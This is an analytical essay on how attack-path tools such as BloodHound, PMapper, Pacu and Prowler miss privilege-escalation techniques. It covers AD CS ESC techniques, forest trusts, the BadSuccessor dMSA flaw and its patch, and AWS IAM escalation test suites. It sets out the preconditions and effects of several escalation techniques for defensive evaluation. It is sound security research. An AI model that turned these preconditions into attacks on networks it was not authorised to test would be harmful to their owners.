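The ADCSESC1 rule describes a template as it is at collection time. Several other techniques let an attacker make up for a condition that does not yet hold. In ESC4, someone who can edit a template's settings turns on the dangerous ones. Schroeder and Christensen found several environments where every computer in the domain had full control of a template. ESC6 replaces condition 2 with a setting on the CA. One of the permissions in ESC7 lets its holder approve pending requests, so condition 4 no longer has to hold. Each of these techniques needs its own rule, because a catalog with only ESC1 would miss networks where one small change would make ESC1 possible.

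By May 2026, SpecterOps had documented edges named after seven of the numbered techniques. It has since added others, including part of ESC14 (*2026-07-29 Release Notes*, 2026). SpecterOps' *Release Summary* (2026) lists support for ESC11 and ESC16 in November. SpecterOps' *CoerceAndRelayNTLMToADCS* describes an edge that covers ESC8, in which an attacker redirects a computer's login attempt to a certificate server.

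| Technique | Coverage in BloodHound |
|---|---|
| ESC1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 10, 13 | Edges named after the technique |
| ESC8 | An edge with another name |
| ESC14 | One scenario, since July 2026 |
| ESC11, ESC16 | Analysis of the relevant CA settings, since November 2026 |
| ESC5 | No edge of its own, but another edge covers control of the CA's server |
| ESC7 | Edges for the two permissions involved, but none named after the technique |
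| ESC2 | None, by choice |
| ESC12, ESC15 | None named after the technique |

The entry for ESC11 and ESC16 may represent less support than the others, because SpecterOps describes the November change as a way to analyse settings, which may not include an edge that the path search can follow. A SpecterOps researcher had written about ESC14 by 1 May 2024, almost 27 months before BloodHound added the edges for its first scenario.

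SpecterOps left out ESC2 because it could not find an end point for the edge. According to SpecterOps' *ADCS Attack Paths in BloodHound — Part 2* (2024), one kind of ESC2 certificate does not let its holder impersonate anyone. The other kind lets its holder issue further certificates, but domain controllers do not accept those for logins by default. The holder could still use them for other purposes, such as signing malicious software, but BloodHound does not represent those attacks. BloodHound includes a ready-made query for finding the affected templates, but no attack path will pass through them.

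SpecterOps also had to decide how certain a derived edge must be. The GoldenCert edge runs from a CA's server to the domain, because someone who controls the server can usually take the CA's private key and sign certificates in anyone's name. If special hardware protects the key, the edge may overstate the danger, although SpecterOps thinks an attacker could probably still take over the environment by other means. BloodHound can also miss attacks, because it draws the edge only if domain controllers accept the CA for logins, and researchers have found ways to exploit some CAs that do not meet this condition.

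ESC9 and ESC10 require the attacker to be able to change a second account's name attributes and request a certificate as that account. SpecterOps notes that many combinations of permissions would be enough, but BloodHound checks for five edge types that each provide both abilities. A principal who has the two abilities through separate permissions would therefore get no edge. simondotsh found a similar gap with DCSync.

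### Domain trusts and the choice between errors

Many of these decisions follow SpecterOps's stated policy of trying to avoid traversable edges that are "not always abusable", because they can produce false attack paths. SpecterOps applied the policy to domain trusts in 2025, and that change shows its downside.

A domain trust lets users from one domain use resources in another. Domains in the same forest trust each other automatically, and administrators can also create trusts between forests. Until version 7.4, BloodHound drew every trust as a traversable edge called TrustedBy, so it reported attack paths across trusts that were secure. SpecterOps' *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2025) explains that an attacker who controls one domain can generally take over the others in the same forest, but a trust between forests does not, with default settings, give the attacker control of the second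 forest.

Version 7.4 replaced TrustedBy with four edge types. SameForestTrust is traversable, while CrossForestTrust is non-traversable and only records that a trust exists. SpoofSIDHistory and AbuseTGTDelegation are also traversable, and BloodHound adds them between forests when it finds a setting that allows the corresponding attack.

The SpoofSIDHistory attack depends on forged identifiers. An intruder who controls one domain claims identifiers that belong to privileged accounts in the other. A filter normally removes them, so the attack works only if someone has relaxed the filter. The domain that grants the access controls this filter, and BloodHound records the filter's state only if it has data from that domain. For this attack, the old and new edges compare as follows:

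| Actual state of the filter | Data from the domain that controls it | Old TrustedBy edge | New edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the attack | Collected | False path | No path, correctly |
| Blocks the attack | Not collected | False path | No path, correctly |
| Allows the attack | Collected | Real path | Real path |
| Allows the attack | Not collected | Real path | Missed path |

The new edges are right in three rows and the old edge in two. Because filters block the attack by default, most trusts between forests should fall in the first two rows, where the new edges do better. They do worse in the last row, where an organisation that collects data only from its own side of a trust could miss a real path that the old version showed. Collecting the data is difficult because each side keeps its own record of the trust's settings, and the two records can disagree. The post also reports that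 Microsoft's own command for reading trusts returned a wrong value.

The rework also added real paths that TrustedBy could not represent. TrustedBy pointed from the domain whose users gain access to the domain that grants it. The AbuseTGTDelegation attack runs in the opposite direction, because the intruder captures the credentials of users who visit from the trusted domain. Version 7.5 added an edge for another attack, which gives an intruder limited access to a domain that does not trust the one the intruder already controls.

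SpecterOps does not apply its policy everywhere. Administrators can require explicit permission for each outside user who logs in across a trust, but BloodHound ignores this restriction because it appears to be rare and would be hard to model. BloodHound also ignores the rule that trust does not pass through a chain of three forests, partly because attackers can often get around it. Both omissions can create false positives. BloodHound follows what is most common in practice, so it assumes that a trust between forests is secure unless the data shows a weakness, and that unusual restrictions are absent. This should reduce total errors across many networks, but networks with unusual settings get a disproportionate share of the errors that remain.

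There are good reasons to keep doubtful edges out of the path search. An edge between two forests can connect every account that reaches its start to everything reachable from its end, so one false edge can create many false paths, as simondotsh found with the Contains edge. In the paid edition, SpecterOps also turns the new certificate edges into findings, one for each affected principal outside the most privileged group, and someone has to investigate them. False edges can also hide real paths, because BloodHound searches for the shortest route to a target and can return a short false path instead of a longer one that works.

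However, a missing path is harder to notice than a false one. The policy suits a team that wants a manageable list of problems to fix, and a penetration tester who needs a route that works. It suits an auditor who wants to know that no route exists much less. The auditor would do better with too many edges than too few, and could rule out the false ones by hand.

BloodHound's users can partly make this choice for themselves. An analyst can query for every CrossForestTrust edge and check the settings on both sides. For certificates, BloodHound draws no edges for ESC9, ESC10 or one form of ESC6 unless SharpHound has read certain settings on the domain controllers, which requires administrator rights that a penetration tester usually lacks. SpecterOps similarly tells testers without those rights that they can edit the collected data as if the settings were weak. The graph then shows every path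 that would exist if they were, and the tester has to confirm the settings before reporting any of them as real.

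## Newly published techniques and the paths they revealed

The certificate techniques relied on settings that had been in Active Directory for years. Windows Server 2025 made a new escalation technique possible. It let someone with the right to create objects in one part of a domain take over the whole domain. Almost 18 months after a researcher published the technique, SpecterOps had not announced a BloodHound edge for it.

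### BadSuccessor

Programs that run in the background, such as databases, log in with service accounts. Windows Server 2025 introduced a new type, the delegated Managed Service Account (dMSA), to replace older service accounts. During the replacement, which Microsoft calls migration, the dMSA takes over the old account's permissions so that the program keeps working.

Gordon (2025), then a researcher at the security company Akamai, found in *BadSuccessor* that the permissions a dMSA inherits depend on a link stored on the dMSA itself, which names the account it replaces. When the dMSA logs in, the domain controller gives it the access of the named account and of every group that account belongs to. As far as Gordon could tell, only domain administrators can run an official migration. But anyone who controlled a dMSA could write the link directly, and the domain controller did not check whether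 a migration had taken place. The attacker needed no permission over the account named in the link.

The easiest way to control a dMSA is to create one. Active Directory sorts its objects into organizational units (OUs), and administrators often let other staff create objects in some of them. By default, a person who creates an object becomes its owner, and an owner can take full control of it. The technique therefore has a modest precondition and a very large effect:

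- **Precondition:** the attacker may create dMSAs in some OU, or controls an existing dMSA, and at least one domain controller runs Windows Server 2025. Sykora (2025), in *Understanding & Mitigating BadSuccessor*, adds that the forest must have a root key that managed service accounts depend on.
- **Effect:** the attacker gains the permissions of any account in the domain, including a domain administrator's, and can also obtain keys that the account uses to log in.

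Even if the organisation does not use dMSAs, installing one new domain controller makes the feature available. The right to create objects then behaves like permission p in the six-object network, where one missing rule hid the route from a container to the whole domain.

### What the 91% figure measures

In 91% of the environments Akamai examined, Gordon found users outside the Domain Admins group who had the permissions for this attack. He does not say how many environments there were or how Akamai chose them. Some of the users may have belonged to other powerful groups, in which case the attack would have gained them little.

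SpecterOps has a similar result with a stricter definition. *The (Near) Return of the King* (Goins, 2025) reports that a colleague analysed the environments of all active BloodHound Enterprise customers and found the create right held outside Tier Zero in every one. Tier Zero is SpecterOps' term for the accounts and systems that control the whole directory, so this count also leaves out the other powerful administrators. Customers who pay for an attack-path product may not be typical, but the two results together make it hard to doubt that the right is common.

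Neither result measures how many of these networks ran Windows Server 2025. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About BadSuccessor* (2025) reports that only 0.7% of the Active Directory domains in a subset of its data had a domain controller running that version. Tenable, which sells security software, notes that other published figures appeared to be higher. If the 91% and 0.7% applied to the same population and were independent, about 0.6% of domains would have been open to the attack in mid-2025. The two samples are too different for this to be a real estimate, but it shows how far the 91% is from the share of domains that were vulnerable.

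Akamai's finding describes the environments it sampled, but Castells, in *Inside BadSuccessor*, writes that "91 percent of real-world domains" have non-administrators with the necessary rights. The figure is more useful as a warning about upgrades, because most of the sampled environments would have become vulnerable as soon as someone installed a Windows Server 2025 domain controller.

### From the report to the patch

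Gordon reported the flaw to Microsoft on 1 April 2025. Microsoft confirmed it but rated it moderate, below the threshold for an immediate fix. Microsoft argued that an attacker would already need specific permissions on a dMSA, which indicate elevated privileges. For attackers who create their own dMSA, it referred Gordon to an earlier bulletin about the risks of the create right.

The bulletin is evidence that the right was never completely harmless. However, Microsoft's argument about elevated privileges is hard to reconcile with the number of ordinary accounts that hold the right. Gordon disagreed with the rating and wrote that he had found no sign that existing tools or practices treated the right as a critical concern.

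He published the technique on 21 May, with Microsoft's approval and before a patch existed. Akamai released a script that lists who can create dMSAs and in which OUs, but kept its own attack code private. Withholding the code gained defenders very little time, as Sykora mentions an attack tool that came out on 23 May. By 2 June Tenable knew of several such tools, although it had seen no sign of real attacks.

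Makers of audit tools also responded quickly. Netwrix's *New Research* announced a test version of PingCastle, an Active Directory audit tool, that warns about risky permissions on OUs. The warning does not appear if the network has no Windows Server 2025 domain controller, though a general table still lists the permissions. The absence of a warning is therefore correct on the day of the audit but stops being reliable once the organisation adds one. Like the first certificate audit tools, these checks show who holds a dangerous right but not who could take over those people's accounts.

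SpecterOps published Sykora's analysis on 27 May. His main mitigation adds entries to each OU that deny the creation of dMSAs, deny changes to the link, and remove the owner's automatic right to change permissions. The entries must be on each OU because Windows evaluates permissions set directly on an OU before inherited ones, so a local entry that allows creation would override a deny entry inherited from the top of the domain. An attacker who can change an OU's permissions can still remove these entries.

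Microsoft released a patch on 12 August, 83 days after publication, and gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-53779.

### After the patch

In *BadSuccessor Is Dead, Long Live BadSuccessor(?)*, Gordon (2025) tested the patch and found that he could still write the link to any account. The patch changed the domain controller, which now rejects the dMSA's login unless the target account also links back to it. An attacker therefore needs write access to both the dMSA and the target account. The right to create a dMSA no longer gives a direct path to a domain administrator.

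After the patch, an attacker who can already edit an account can still use a dMSA to gain that account's permissions and keys, and an attacker who already controls the domain can still use one to extract keys. Older techniques achieve both results, but they have different requirements and leave different traces in the logs. Tenable's *BadSuccessor Dangerous dMSA Permissions* therefore advises organisations to restrict who can create and change dMSAs even after installing the patch.

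Goins considers the first use more important than it sounds. Permission to edit an account's attributes does not always let an attacker take it over. Two of the established methods work only with certificate services, and a third works mainly on computer accounts. Without certificate services, an attacker who could edit a user account might have had to guess its password offline, which fails if the password is strong. The remaining form of BadSuccessor works on user accounts even without certificate services, but it requires the create right on an OU, write access to the target or to two of its attributes, and a Windows Server 2025 domain controller.

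Goins predicts that takeover will work "9 out of 10 times" once the new servers are common. This is a guess based on how widespread the create right is, and it applies only to attackers who already have write access to a target.

The remaining technique received much less attention than the original. Goins reports about 158,000 views on Twitter for the first announcement and 15,000 for the follow-up, and admits he did not understand the new attack at first. A developer who updates a catalog from widely discussed disclosures could easily have learned about the flaw and the patch but missed the technique that still worked after the patch.

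### No edge in BloodHound

Sykora's post includes a sketch of BadSuccessor as a graph connecting the attacker, a dMSA and an administrator's account. One edge represents the attacker's rights over the dMSA, and another shows that the dMSA supersedes the administrator's account. Together they justify a third edge, from the attacker to the administrator's account, which Sykora labels ImpersonateSupersededAccount. A second sketch has the same structure but ends with the theft of the administrator's keys.

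The third edge works like a derived edge in BloodHound, but the sketch assumes that the dMSA and its link already exist. In the more common case, the attacker creates both after the collector has run. A rule for that case would have to leave out the dMSA and connect the attacker directly to the domain. For a principal p, an OU o and a domain d, it could take this form:

CanCreateDMSA(p, o) and Contains(d, o) and HasRootKey(d) and HasUnpatched2025Controller(d) → ControlsDomain(p, d)

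SpecterOps had not released such a rule by 19 November 2026, 547 days after BadSuccessor was published. Its March 2026 list of edge types for Active Directory and Azure has no edge for BadSuccessor, dMSAs or the right to create objects. SpecterOps' *Release Notes* (2026), which summarise each release through 19 November, do not mention one either.

Sykora wrote a query that BloodHound users could run to find some of the exposed accounts. It lists principals outside Tier Zero who have full control of an OU, own it, or can change its permissions or owner. It misses accounts that have only the create right, because BloodHound has no edge type for that right. Gordon's attack needs only that right on an OU, so these accounts are also exposed, and they are the ones administrators are least likely to worry about.

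There are plausible reasons not to add the edge. The direct route was open for less than three months after publication, and few domains had the necessary server. The rule would also have to check whether every Windows Server 2025 domain controller is patched, since one unpatched controller would presumably be enough for the attack to work. Because BloodHound omits deny entries, an administrator who followed Sykora's advice would still see the path after blocking it.

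The patched form of the technique leaves a smaller gap in BloodHound's catalog. BloodHound's traversable GenericWrite edge runs from a principal to any account whose attributes that principal can edit. In a network without certificate services, such an edge to a user account might not have been exploitable. BadSuccessor makes many of these edges exploitable, so some false positives became real paths without any change to the catalog. BloodHound still lacks an edge for a principal who can write only the two attributes that Goins names.

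### Why a catalog goes out of date

A catalog can be incomplete from the beginning because nobody has described a technique that has always worked, as with ESC1 before June 2021. Sometimes developers know a technique but apply it too narrowly. BloodHound had an edge for users and computers that keep an old identifier from another domain and the access it grants. Groups can keep old identifiers too, and SpecterOps' *2025-07-29 Release Notes (v8.0.0)* (2025) describe this as the same type of risk, but the edge did not cover groups until version 8.0. Earlier no-path results were wrong if a path depended on such a group.

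A product update can also create a technique. A BloodHound result that ignored BadSuccessor was correct until an organisation installed Windows Server 2025, after which it could be false even though nobody had changed a permission. New AWS services and new kinds of identity have the same effect. According to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026), BloodHound Enterprise added support in July 2026 for Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for AI agents.

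One update can lead to several techniques. In *New Check*, a feature request on Netwrix's community site, a customer asks for a check on the create right because of another dMSA technique, which the security company Huntress described. A catalog that encoded only Gordon's attack might not cover it.

Patches cause the opposite problem, false paths. After Microsoft narrowed BadSuccessor, a rule based on the May description would have produced them in every patched network. Deleting the rule would have hidden real paths in unpatched networks and the technique that still worked after the patch. Developers would need one rule for unpatched domain controllers and another, with stricter conditions, for patched ones.

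SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* describes a flaw that Microsoft disclosed in July 2024 in VMware's ESXi, software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server. If an ESXi server belonged to an Active Directory domain, it gave full administrative control to any group named "ESX Admins", even if the organisation had never meant to create that group. Anyone who could create a group with this name and join it would control the server and every virtual machine on it, possibly including domain controllers. Analysing Active Directory permissions could not have revealed this path, because the rule was in VMware's software. VMware fixed version 8 but offered only a workaround for version 7, so whether a graph should include the path depends on which version an organisation runs and whether it applied the workaround.

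If a newly published technique had always worked, users should distrust every earlier no-path result it could affect. If a product update created the technique, they need to know when the organisation installed that update. After a patch, they should check whether reported paths still work.

### How long the gaps last

BadSuccessor and four other techniques give some idea of how long BloodHound users may wait for an edge after a technique is published. Three of the five techniques were published on the same day, when *Certified Pre-Owned* and the first description of shadow credentials appeared.

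| Technique | Precondition and effect | Published | Edge in BloodHound | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC1 (certificate services) | A template lets the requester choose the name in a login certificate; the requester can log in as anyone | 17 June 2021 | 24 January 2024 | 951 days |
| Shadow credentials | The attacker can edit the login keys registered for an account, and can log in as that account | 17 June 2021 | By 4 March 2026 | At most 4.7 years |
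| Relayed login to a certificate server (ESC8) | The attacker can redirect a computer's login attempt, and obtains a certificate for that computer | 17 June 2021 | After January 2024 and by 4 March 2026 | 2.6 to 4.7 years |
| ESC14, Scenario A | The attacker can edit the certificates linked to an account, and can log in as that account | By 1 May 2024 | 29 July 2026 | At least 819 days |
| BadSuccessor, before the patch | The attacker can create a dMSA in an OU, and gains the permissions of any account | 21 May 2025 | None by 19 November 2026 | At least 547 days |

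The dates for shadow credentials and relayed logins are the latest possible ones, taken from SpecterOps' March 2026 edge list, which includes both. The relay edge cannot be older than BloodHound's certificate support, which began in January 2024. The lag for shadow credentials may have been much shorter than the table's upper limit, because the technique depends mainly on one permission over one attribute. For the other four techniques, the lag was at least 547 days.

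Even after a long lag, BloodHound may have missed few paths. Before July 2026, the GenericWrite edge already covered anyone who could use ESC14 through general write access to an account. SpecterOps then added two edges for people with narrower permissions. One covers write access to the certificate-mapping attribute, and the other covers write access to Public-Information, a set of attributes that includes the mapping attribute. An administrator could easily grant the second permission without realising that it lets someone log in as the account's owner.

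For some additions, the lag between a technique's disclosure and its new edge is hard to define. On 23 March 2026, SpecterOps added edges to BloodHound for federated identity credentials in Entra ID, which let an outside system log in as an Entra application without storing a password for it. An attacker who controls the outside system can then act as the application. Microsoft intended the login to work this way, so there is no obvious disclosure date. The path became possible whenever an organisation set up such a credential, but BloodHound could not show it until the March release.

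The table is also selective, because it includes only published techniques. It omits flaws in current systems that nobody has noticed and techniques that attackers keep secret. Attackers may exploit a secret technique for years before it is published and the lag begins. An average of the completed lags would also be too low because it would leave out BadSuccessor and every other published technique that still has no edge.

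The sample may also favor BloodHound because SpecterOps or its researchers published work on four of the five techniques, which gave BloodHound's developers early access to the details. Tools whose developers learn of each technique from outside may take longer to add edges. However, SpecterOps' blog covered BadSuccessor, the only technique in the table from another company, within six days, and BloodHound still had no edge for it almost 18 months later.

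## Tests of AWS tools against known escalation techniques

Testers have measured what share of known AWS escalation techniques a tool covers. They put known techniques into a test account, run the tools on it and count how many techniques each tool reports. This shows a tool's coverage on a given day, whereas the history of a single technique such as BadSuccessor shows how long users waited for an edge.

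### From 21 techniques to 31 test cases

Most of these tests start from a list of 21 ways to escalate privileges in AWS, which Spencer Gietzen published in 2018 in *Intro*, an article for the penetration-testing company Rhino Security Labs. Some of the techniques came from earlier research at the security company CyberArk. Each entry gives the permissions an attacker needs and what the attacker gains. For example, an attacker with permission to edit a policy that applies to them can write a new version that allows everything. Other techniques help only in some accounts. An attacker who can create access keys for other users gains those users' permissions, which could be nothing new or full control.

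In 2019 Gerben Kleijn of the security consultancy Bishop Fox tried out all 21 techniques, for which he had to create dozens of users, roles and policies. He describes the work in *Well, That Escalated Quickly*. Seth Art, also at Bishop Fox, later automated the setup. The first part of his *IAM Vulnerable*, from August 2021, presents a program that creates 255 objects in a test account, including a user and a role for each technique, because some techniques work only for users and others only for roles.

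IAM Vulnerable has 31 test cases, made up of Gietzen's 21 techniques and ten more. Art calls each one a path, but most are single steps that a graph would show as one edge. Sorted into Kleijn's five categories, they are:

| Category | Example | Gietzen's list | IAM Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions over other users | Create an access key for another user | 3 | 3 |
| Permissions over policies and groups | Attach a more powerful policy to oneself | 9 | 9 |
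| Changing who may take on a role | Add oneself to the principals a role accepts | 1 | 1 |
| Passing a role to a service | Start a virtual machine that has an administrator's role | 6 | 10 |
| Other uses of AWS services | Replace the code of a program that runs with a powerful role | 2 | 8 |
| Total | | 21 | 31 |

### What four tools found in 2021

In the second part of Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* (September 2021), Art ran four open-source tools on the test account. PMapper and AWSPX build graphs. Pacu, Rhino's own attack toolkit, and Cloudsplaining, from Salesforce, compare permissions with a list of dangerous combinations. For the main count, Art used each technique in its simplest form, with all the permissions in one policy and every other requirement met.

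His table gives a total for each tool. Splitting the totals by where the test cases came from shows large differences:

| Tool | Gietzen's 21 | The ten additions | All 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Pacu | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Cloudsplaining | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| AWSPX | 13 | 1 | 14 |

PMapper found the most techniques but missed six that had been public for three years, including adding oneself to a more powerful group. Pacu found exactly the techniques on Rhino's list.

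Three of the 31 techniques were not found by any of the tools. The three are placing a login key on a running virtual machine, updating an existing CloudFormation stack, and opening an existing notebook in SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service. In each case the attacker takes over a resource that already has a role, and so does not need permission to pass one.

### Catalog gaps and evaluation gaps

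When a tool misses a technique in its simplest form, it most likely has a catalog gap, meaning it doesn't model that edge type. Art's other table covers evaluation gaps, where a tool has the rule but incorrectly determines whether it applies.

| What the tool has to handle | Tools that handled it | Typical error otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions split between several policies | PMapper, Pacu | False negative |
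| Chains of more than one step | PMapper, AWSPX | False negative |
| Policies that allow everything except a list | PMapper, AWSPX, Cloudsplaining | False negative |
| Limits on which resources a permission covers | PMapper, AWSPX | False positive |
| Whether a role accepts the service | PMapper, AWSPX | False positive |
| A deny statement in a second policy | PMapper, Pacu | False positive |
| Limits set for a whole organisation | PMapper | False positive |
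| Conditions on a permission | None | Either |

To test how tools handle conditions, Art built two roles with the same dangerous permission, one with a condition that is always true and the other with a condition that is always false. A tool that ignores conditions treats the two roles alike, so it gets one wrong. PMapper let users work through conditions by hand in one kind of query, but its ready-made escalation query did not fully evaluate them. Some conditions depend on facts that no tool can collect in advance, such as the network address an attacker will use.

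Some of the false positives are useful warnings. Pacu and Cloudsplaining report a dangerous permission even if the account has no suitable role to use it on. Someone may later create such a role and make the permission exploitable, just as installing one Windows Server 2025 domain controller made old permissions dangerous.

Better handling of split permissions improves a tool's results for every technique in its catalog that needs more than one permission, and its developers can make this improvement using AWS's documentation. The 22 that PMapper found is a best case because Art's simple setups left out most causes of evaluation gaps. In a real account, PMapper could miss an instance of a technique that it found in the test.

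PMapper and Pacu together found 28 of the 31 techniques, and the other two tools added none. Even so, running both can miss a path when each tool finds only part of it. Suppose that Alice can assume a role called Builder. Builder can change the login key of a development machine in Glue, AWS's data-processing service, and that machine runs with an administrator's role. PMapper draws the edge from Alice to Builder but no further, because it has no rule for Glue. Pacu reports that Builder can escalate but doesn't connect this to Alice, because it does not follow chains. As a result, neither tool reports that Alice can become an administrator.

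In the earlier notation, if R₁ and R₂ are two catalogs:

Reach(s; R₁, D) ∪ Reach(s; R₂, D) ⊆ Reach(s; R₁ ∪ R₂, D)

The set on the right can be larger, because a route may take one step from R₁ and the next from R₂. Someone has to join the two reports by hand to find such routes.

### A clean report after incomplete repairs

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the same 31 cases to test a repair tool. *IAM-Deescalate* describes the tool, which runs PMapper to find principals that can become administrators, then adds deny statements that remove as few permissions as possible. In the test, the January 2022 version of PMapper found 24 of the 31 techniques, while Pacu again found 21 and Cloudsplaining 19. PMapper could now detect escalation through stack updates and changes to another user's password, which left two techniques that no tool found.

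Unit 42 then applied the repairs and ran all three scanners again.

| | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques found before the repairs | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Techniques reported after the repairs | 0 | 5 | 19, of which 14 no longer worked |
| Working techniques missed after the repairs | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Blocked techniques that the tool never reports | 0 | 8 | 10 |

After the repair, PMapper reported no remaining problems, but seven of the 31 techniques still worked. The repair tool had fixed only what PMapper could find, so running PMapper again could not reveal the remaining techniques. Pacu and Cloudsplaining each reported five of the seven. Cloudsplaining also raised 14 false alarms because it evaluates each policy separately and did not account for a new deny statement that cancelled an old permission.

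The last row of the table contains results that are correct by accident. For example, Pacu reported no problem with CodeBuild, AWS's service for building software, before or after the repairs. The second result was correct, but Pacu would have given it even if the repairs had failed. Unit 42 marked these results separately, so the test is more informative than one that only counts correct answers. An administrator can check a single technique the same way by setting it up in a test account and running the tool. If the tool reports nothing there, the lack of a finding in the real account is not evidence that the account is safe from that technique.

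### A catalog of 65 techniques

Art later moved to Datadog, a monitoring software company, and compiled a larger public catalog. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) announced it on 17 December 2025 with 65 entries. Of these, 27 (42%) were not detected by any of the open-source tools that Datadog evaluated.

The announcement does not list the tools, but the newsletter tl;dr sec gives Prowler, Cloudsplaining, PMapper and Pacu as examples. The figure also leaves out commercial products.

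Each entry in pathfinding.cloud has an identifier and a fixed set of fields that other programs can read. The entry for starting a virtual machine with someone else's role, ec2-001, contains the following:

| Field | Content of ec2-001 |
|---|---|
| Required permissions | Pass a role to a service; start a virtual machine |
| Additional permissions | List the account's roles; read their details |
| Prerequisites for gaining another role | A role exists that virtual machines may use, with the profile that attaches it to a machine |
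| Prerequisites for administrator access | The same, and the role has administrator permissions |
| First documented | Gietzen, 2018 |

Other fields describe remedies, name the tools that detect the technique and, where possible, link to the lines of source code that do so.

The required permissions and the first set of prerequisites can serve directly as a rule for a derived edge. For a principal p and a role r:

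CanPass(p, r) and CanStartMachine(p) and AcceptsMachines(r) and HasProfile(r) → Controls(p, r)

A graph tool does not need a separate rule for administrator access, because the path search already checks whether r is an administrator or leads to one.

The rule leaves out the additional permissions. They help an attacker find a suitable role, but the attacker could get that information from another compromised account. A tool that required them would report no path for a principal that could escalate without them.

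According to Art, students find prerequisites one of the hardest parts of the subject. He explains them with Lambda, the AWS service that runs small programs called functions. An attacker who can replace a function's code can use the function's role, but gains administrator access only if:

- the account has at least one function,
- the function has a role,
- the role has administrator permissions,
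- something runs the function after the attacker has changed it.

If the attacker also has permission to run functions, the last prerequisite is unnecessary. Art records this combination as a variant with its own identifier, because some tools detect one version but not the other. A tool that covers only the version with both permissions would miss an attacker who can only change the code and wait for a scheduled run. Gietzen pointed out in 2018 that if a function exists, something probably runs it.

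Datadog built a test environment for every catalog entry, with a script that carries out the attack, to keep out techniques that do not work. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) describes the collection's growth to more than 100 environments, including routes with several steps and routes between AWS accounts. In one, a user reaches a storage area by assuming three roles in turn. A tool that lists only the last role as having access misses the user and the first two roles. Cases like this test a tool's catalog and also its path search, which most of the 31 original cases did not test.

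The 42% also depends on which techniques the catalog includes. In December 2025 Art had not decided whether to include permissions to read places where people often leave passwords, such as a function's settings. These permissions allow escalation only if someone has stored a useful password there. He had created a category for such techniques but left it empty, so the 65 entries do not include them.

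### Why near-copies go unencoded

In one technique on Gietzen's list, an attacker who is allowed to pass a role to CloudFormation and create a stack can have the service create resources with that role's permissions. CloudFormation also offers stack sets, which create stacks from one template in several accounts or regions. An attacker can get much the same result by passing a role to a stack set and creating stacks from it, but Art found that nobody had documented this version.

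Art suggests that such techniques are "known in theory to some" because they resemble documented ones. A penetration tester who knows the stack technique would probably think of stack sets when looking at an account that allows them. But there is little reason to publish an article about such a small variation, and tool developers work largely from published articles. Their rules usually test for particular operations, so a rule that requires permission to create a stack does not match a principal who can create only stack sets.

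AWS adds services that accept roles, and each one can produce another near-copy. In his 2021 comparison, Art wrote that every such service needs checking, as does every service whose existing resources might run with a powerful role. The entries PMapper misses include two for App Runner, a service for hosting web applications, and one for Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for AI agents. PMapper's last release was in January 2022, so its rules don't cover later additions to AWS. Art wrote that gaps can also arise because developers who do maintain their tools may not know the latest research.

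A developer could write one general rule for passing a role to any service that runs code, but someone would have to maintain a list of the operations it covers. Hu and colleagues' TAC, which derives its rules from AWS documentation, is one attempt to avoid waiting for a separate article about each technique.

### Changes since December 2025

Art and Maher (2026), in *Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups*, still counted 65 entries in January. Both the techniques and the tools have changed since then, so the 42% may no longer be accurate. Art (2026) reported at a conference that he had used an AI-assisted search to find "over a dozen" new AWS techniques, equal to about a fifth of the December catalog. He tested each one in a lab before publishing it.

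Prowler, an open-source scanner that mainly checks compliance with security standards, has added graph queries based on pathfinding.cloud. One of them, *Identity Center Permission Set Escalation (SSO-001)*, covers Identity Center, the AWS service that gives staff access to an organisation's accounts. A principal with three particular permissions in Identity Center can create a set of administrator permissions and assign it to themselves for any account in the organisation.

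The published query also shows that an evaluation gap can remain after a catalog gap has closed. It checks for each permission by its full name, or by a wildcard that covers all of Identity Center or all of AWS. AWS policies can also use partial wildcards, such as one that covers every operation whose name begins with "Create". As written, the query would miss a principal who received any of the three permissions that way. It also reads only allow statements, so it can report principals whom a deny statement blocks.

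According to Prowler's documentation, a query commonly returns nothing because the account does not contain the pattern, the scan lacked permission to read some data, or the server was unavailable. That list is fair for a single query, but when every query returns nothing, the account may still contain an escalation path that no query covers.

SpecterOps' AWS products appeared too late to be included in any of these tests. *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (SpecterOps, 2026) announced AWS support for the paid edition of BloodHound in July, and *AWSHound* (SpecterOps, 2026) introduced an open-source collector in August. The paid edition's first version covers the services that SpecterOps most often uses for escalation in client work. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it favors techniques that SpecterOps' testers already know.

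In the most recent comparison, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026), the developer of a scanner called cloud-audit tested it against four others in April 2026. The results need more caution because, as the developer discloses, 25 of the 57 techniques (44%) came from cloud-audit's own catalog. The other 32 came from IAM Vulnerable. Of those, Prowler found 31, cloud-audit 28, Cloudsplaining 20, PMapper 14 and CloudFox 1. CloudFox's score means little because it is a reconnaissance tool, not designed to detect escalation.

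PMapper's result of 14 techniques is hard to believe, because Unit 42 had used the same version, 1.1.5, and it detected 24 of 31. This time PMapper missed 11 techniques that it had detected in Unit 42's test, including the creation of access keys for other users, and detected one that Unit 42 had recorded as missed. The developer searched each tool's output for the names of resources and techniques, and warns that this method makes mistakes. For CloudFox, it initially produced a count of 36 of the 57 techniques instead of 4.

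Prowler's score also needs checking. According to the post, Prowler's two main escalation checks cover roughly the same 22 patterns as Cloudsplaining, which does not explain why Prowler found 11 more cases. If the result is right, Prowler now detects all three techniques that no tool found in 2021.

Some of the misses reflect disagreements about preconditions. For example, cloud-audit does not report a principal that can attach policies to a role unless that principal can also assume the role. This requirement makes sense for a user who can attach policies to a role, but a role that can attach policies to itself can escalate without permission to assume any role.

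### Why the scores overstate coverage

All these tests use published techniques, and the tools' developers built their catalogs from the same publications. Cloudsplaining's documentation, for example, repeated Gietzen's descriptions almost word for word in June 2026. A high score on his 21 techniques mostly shows that the developers encoded his list correctly.

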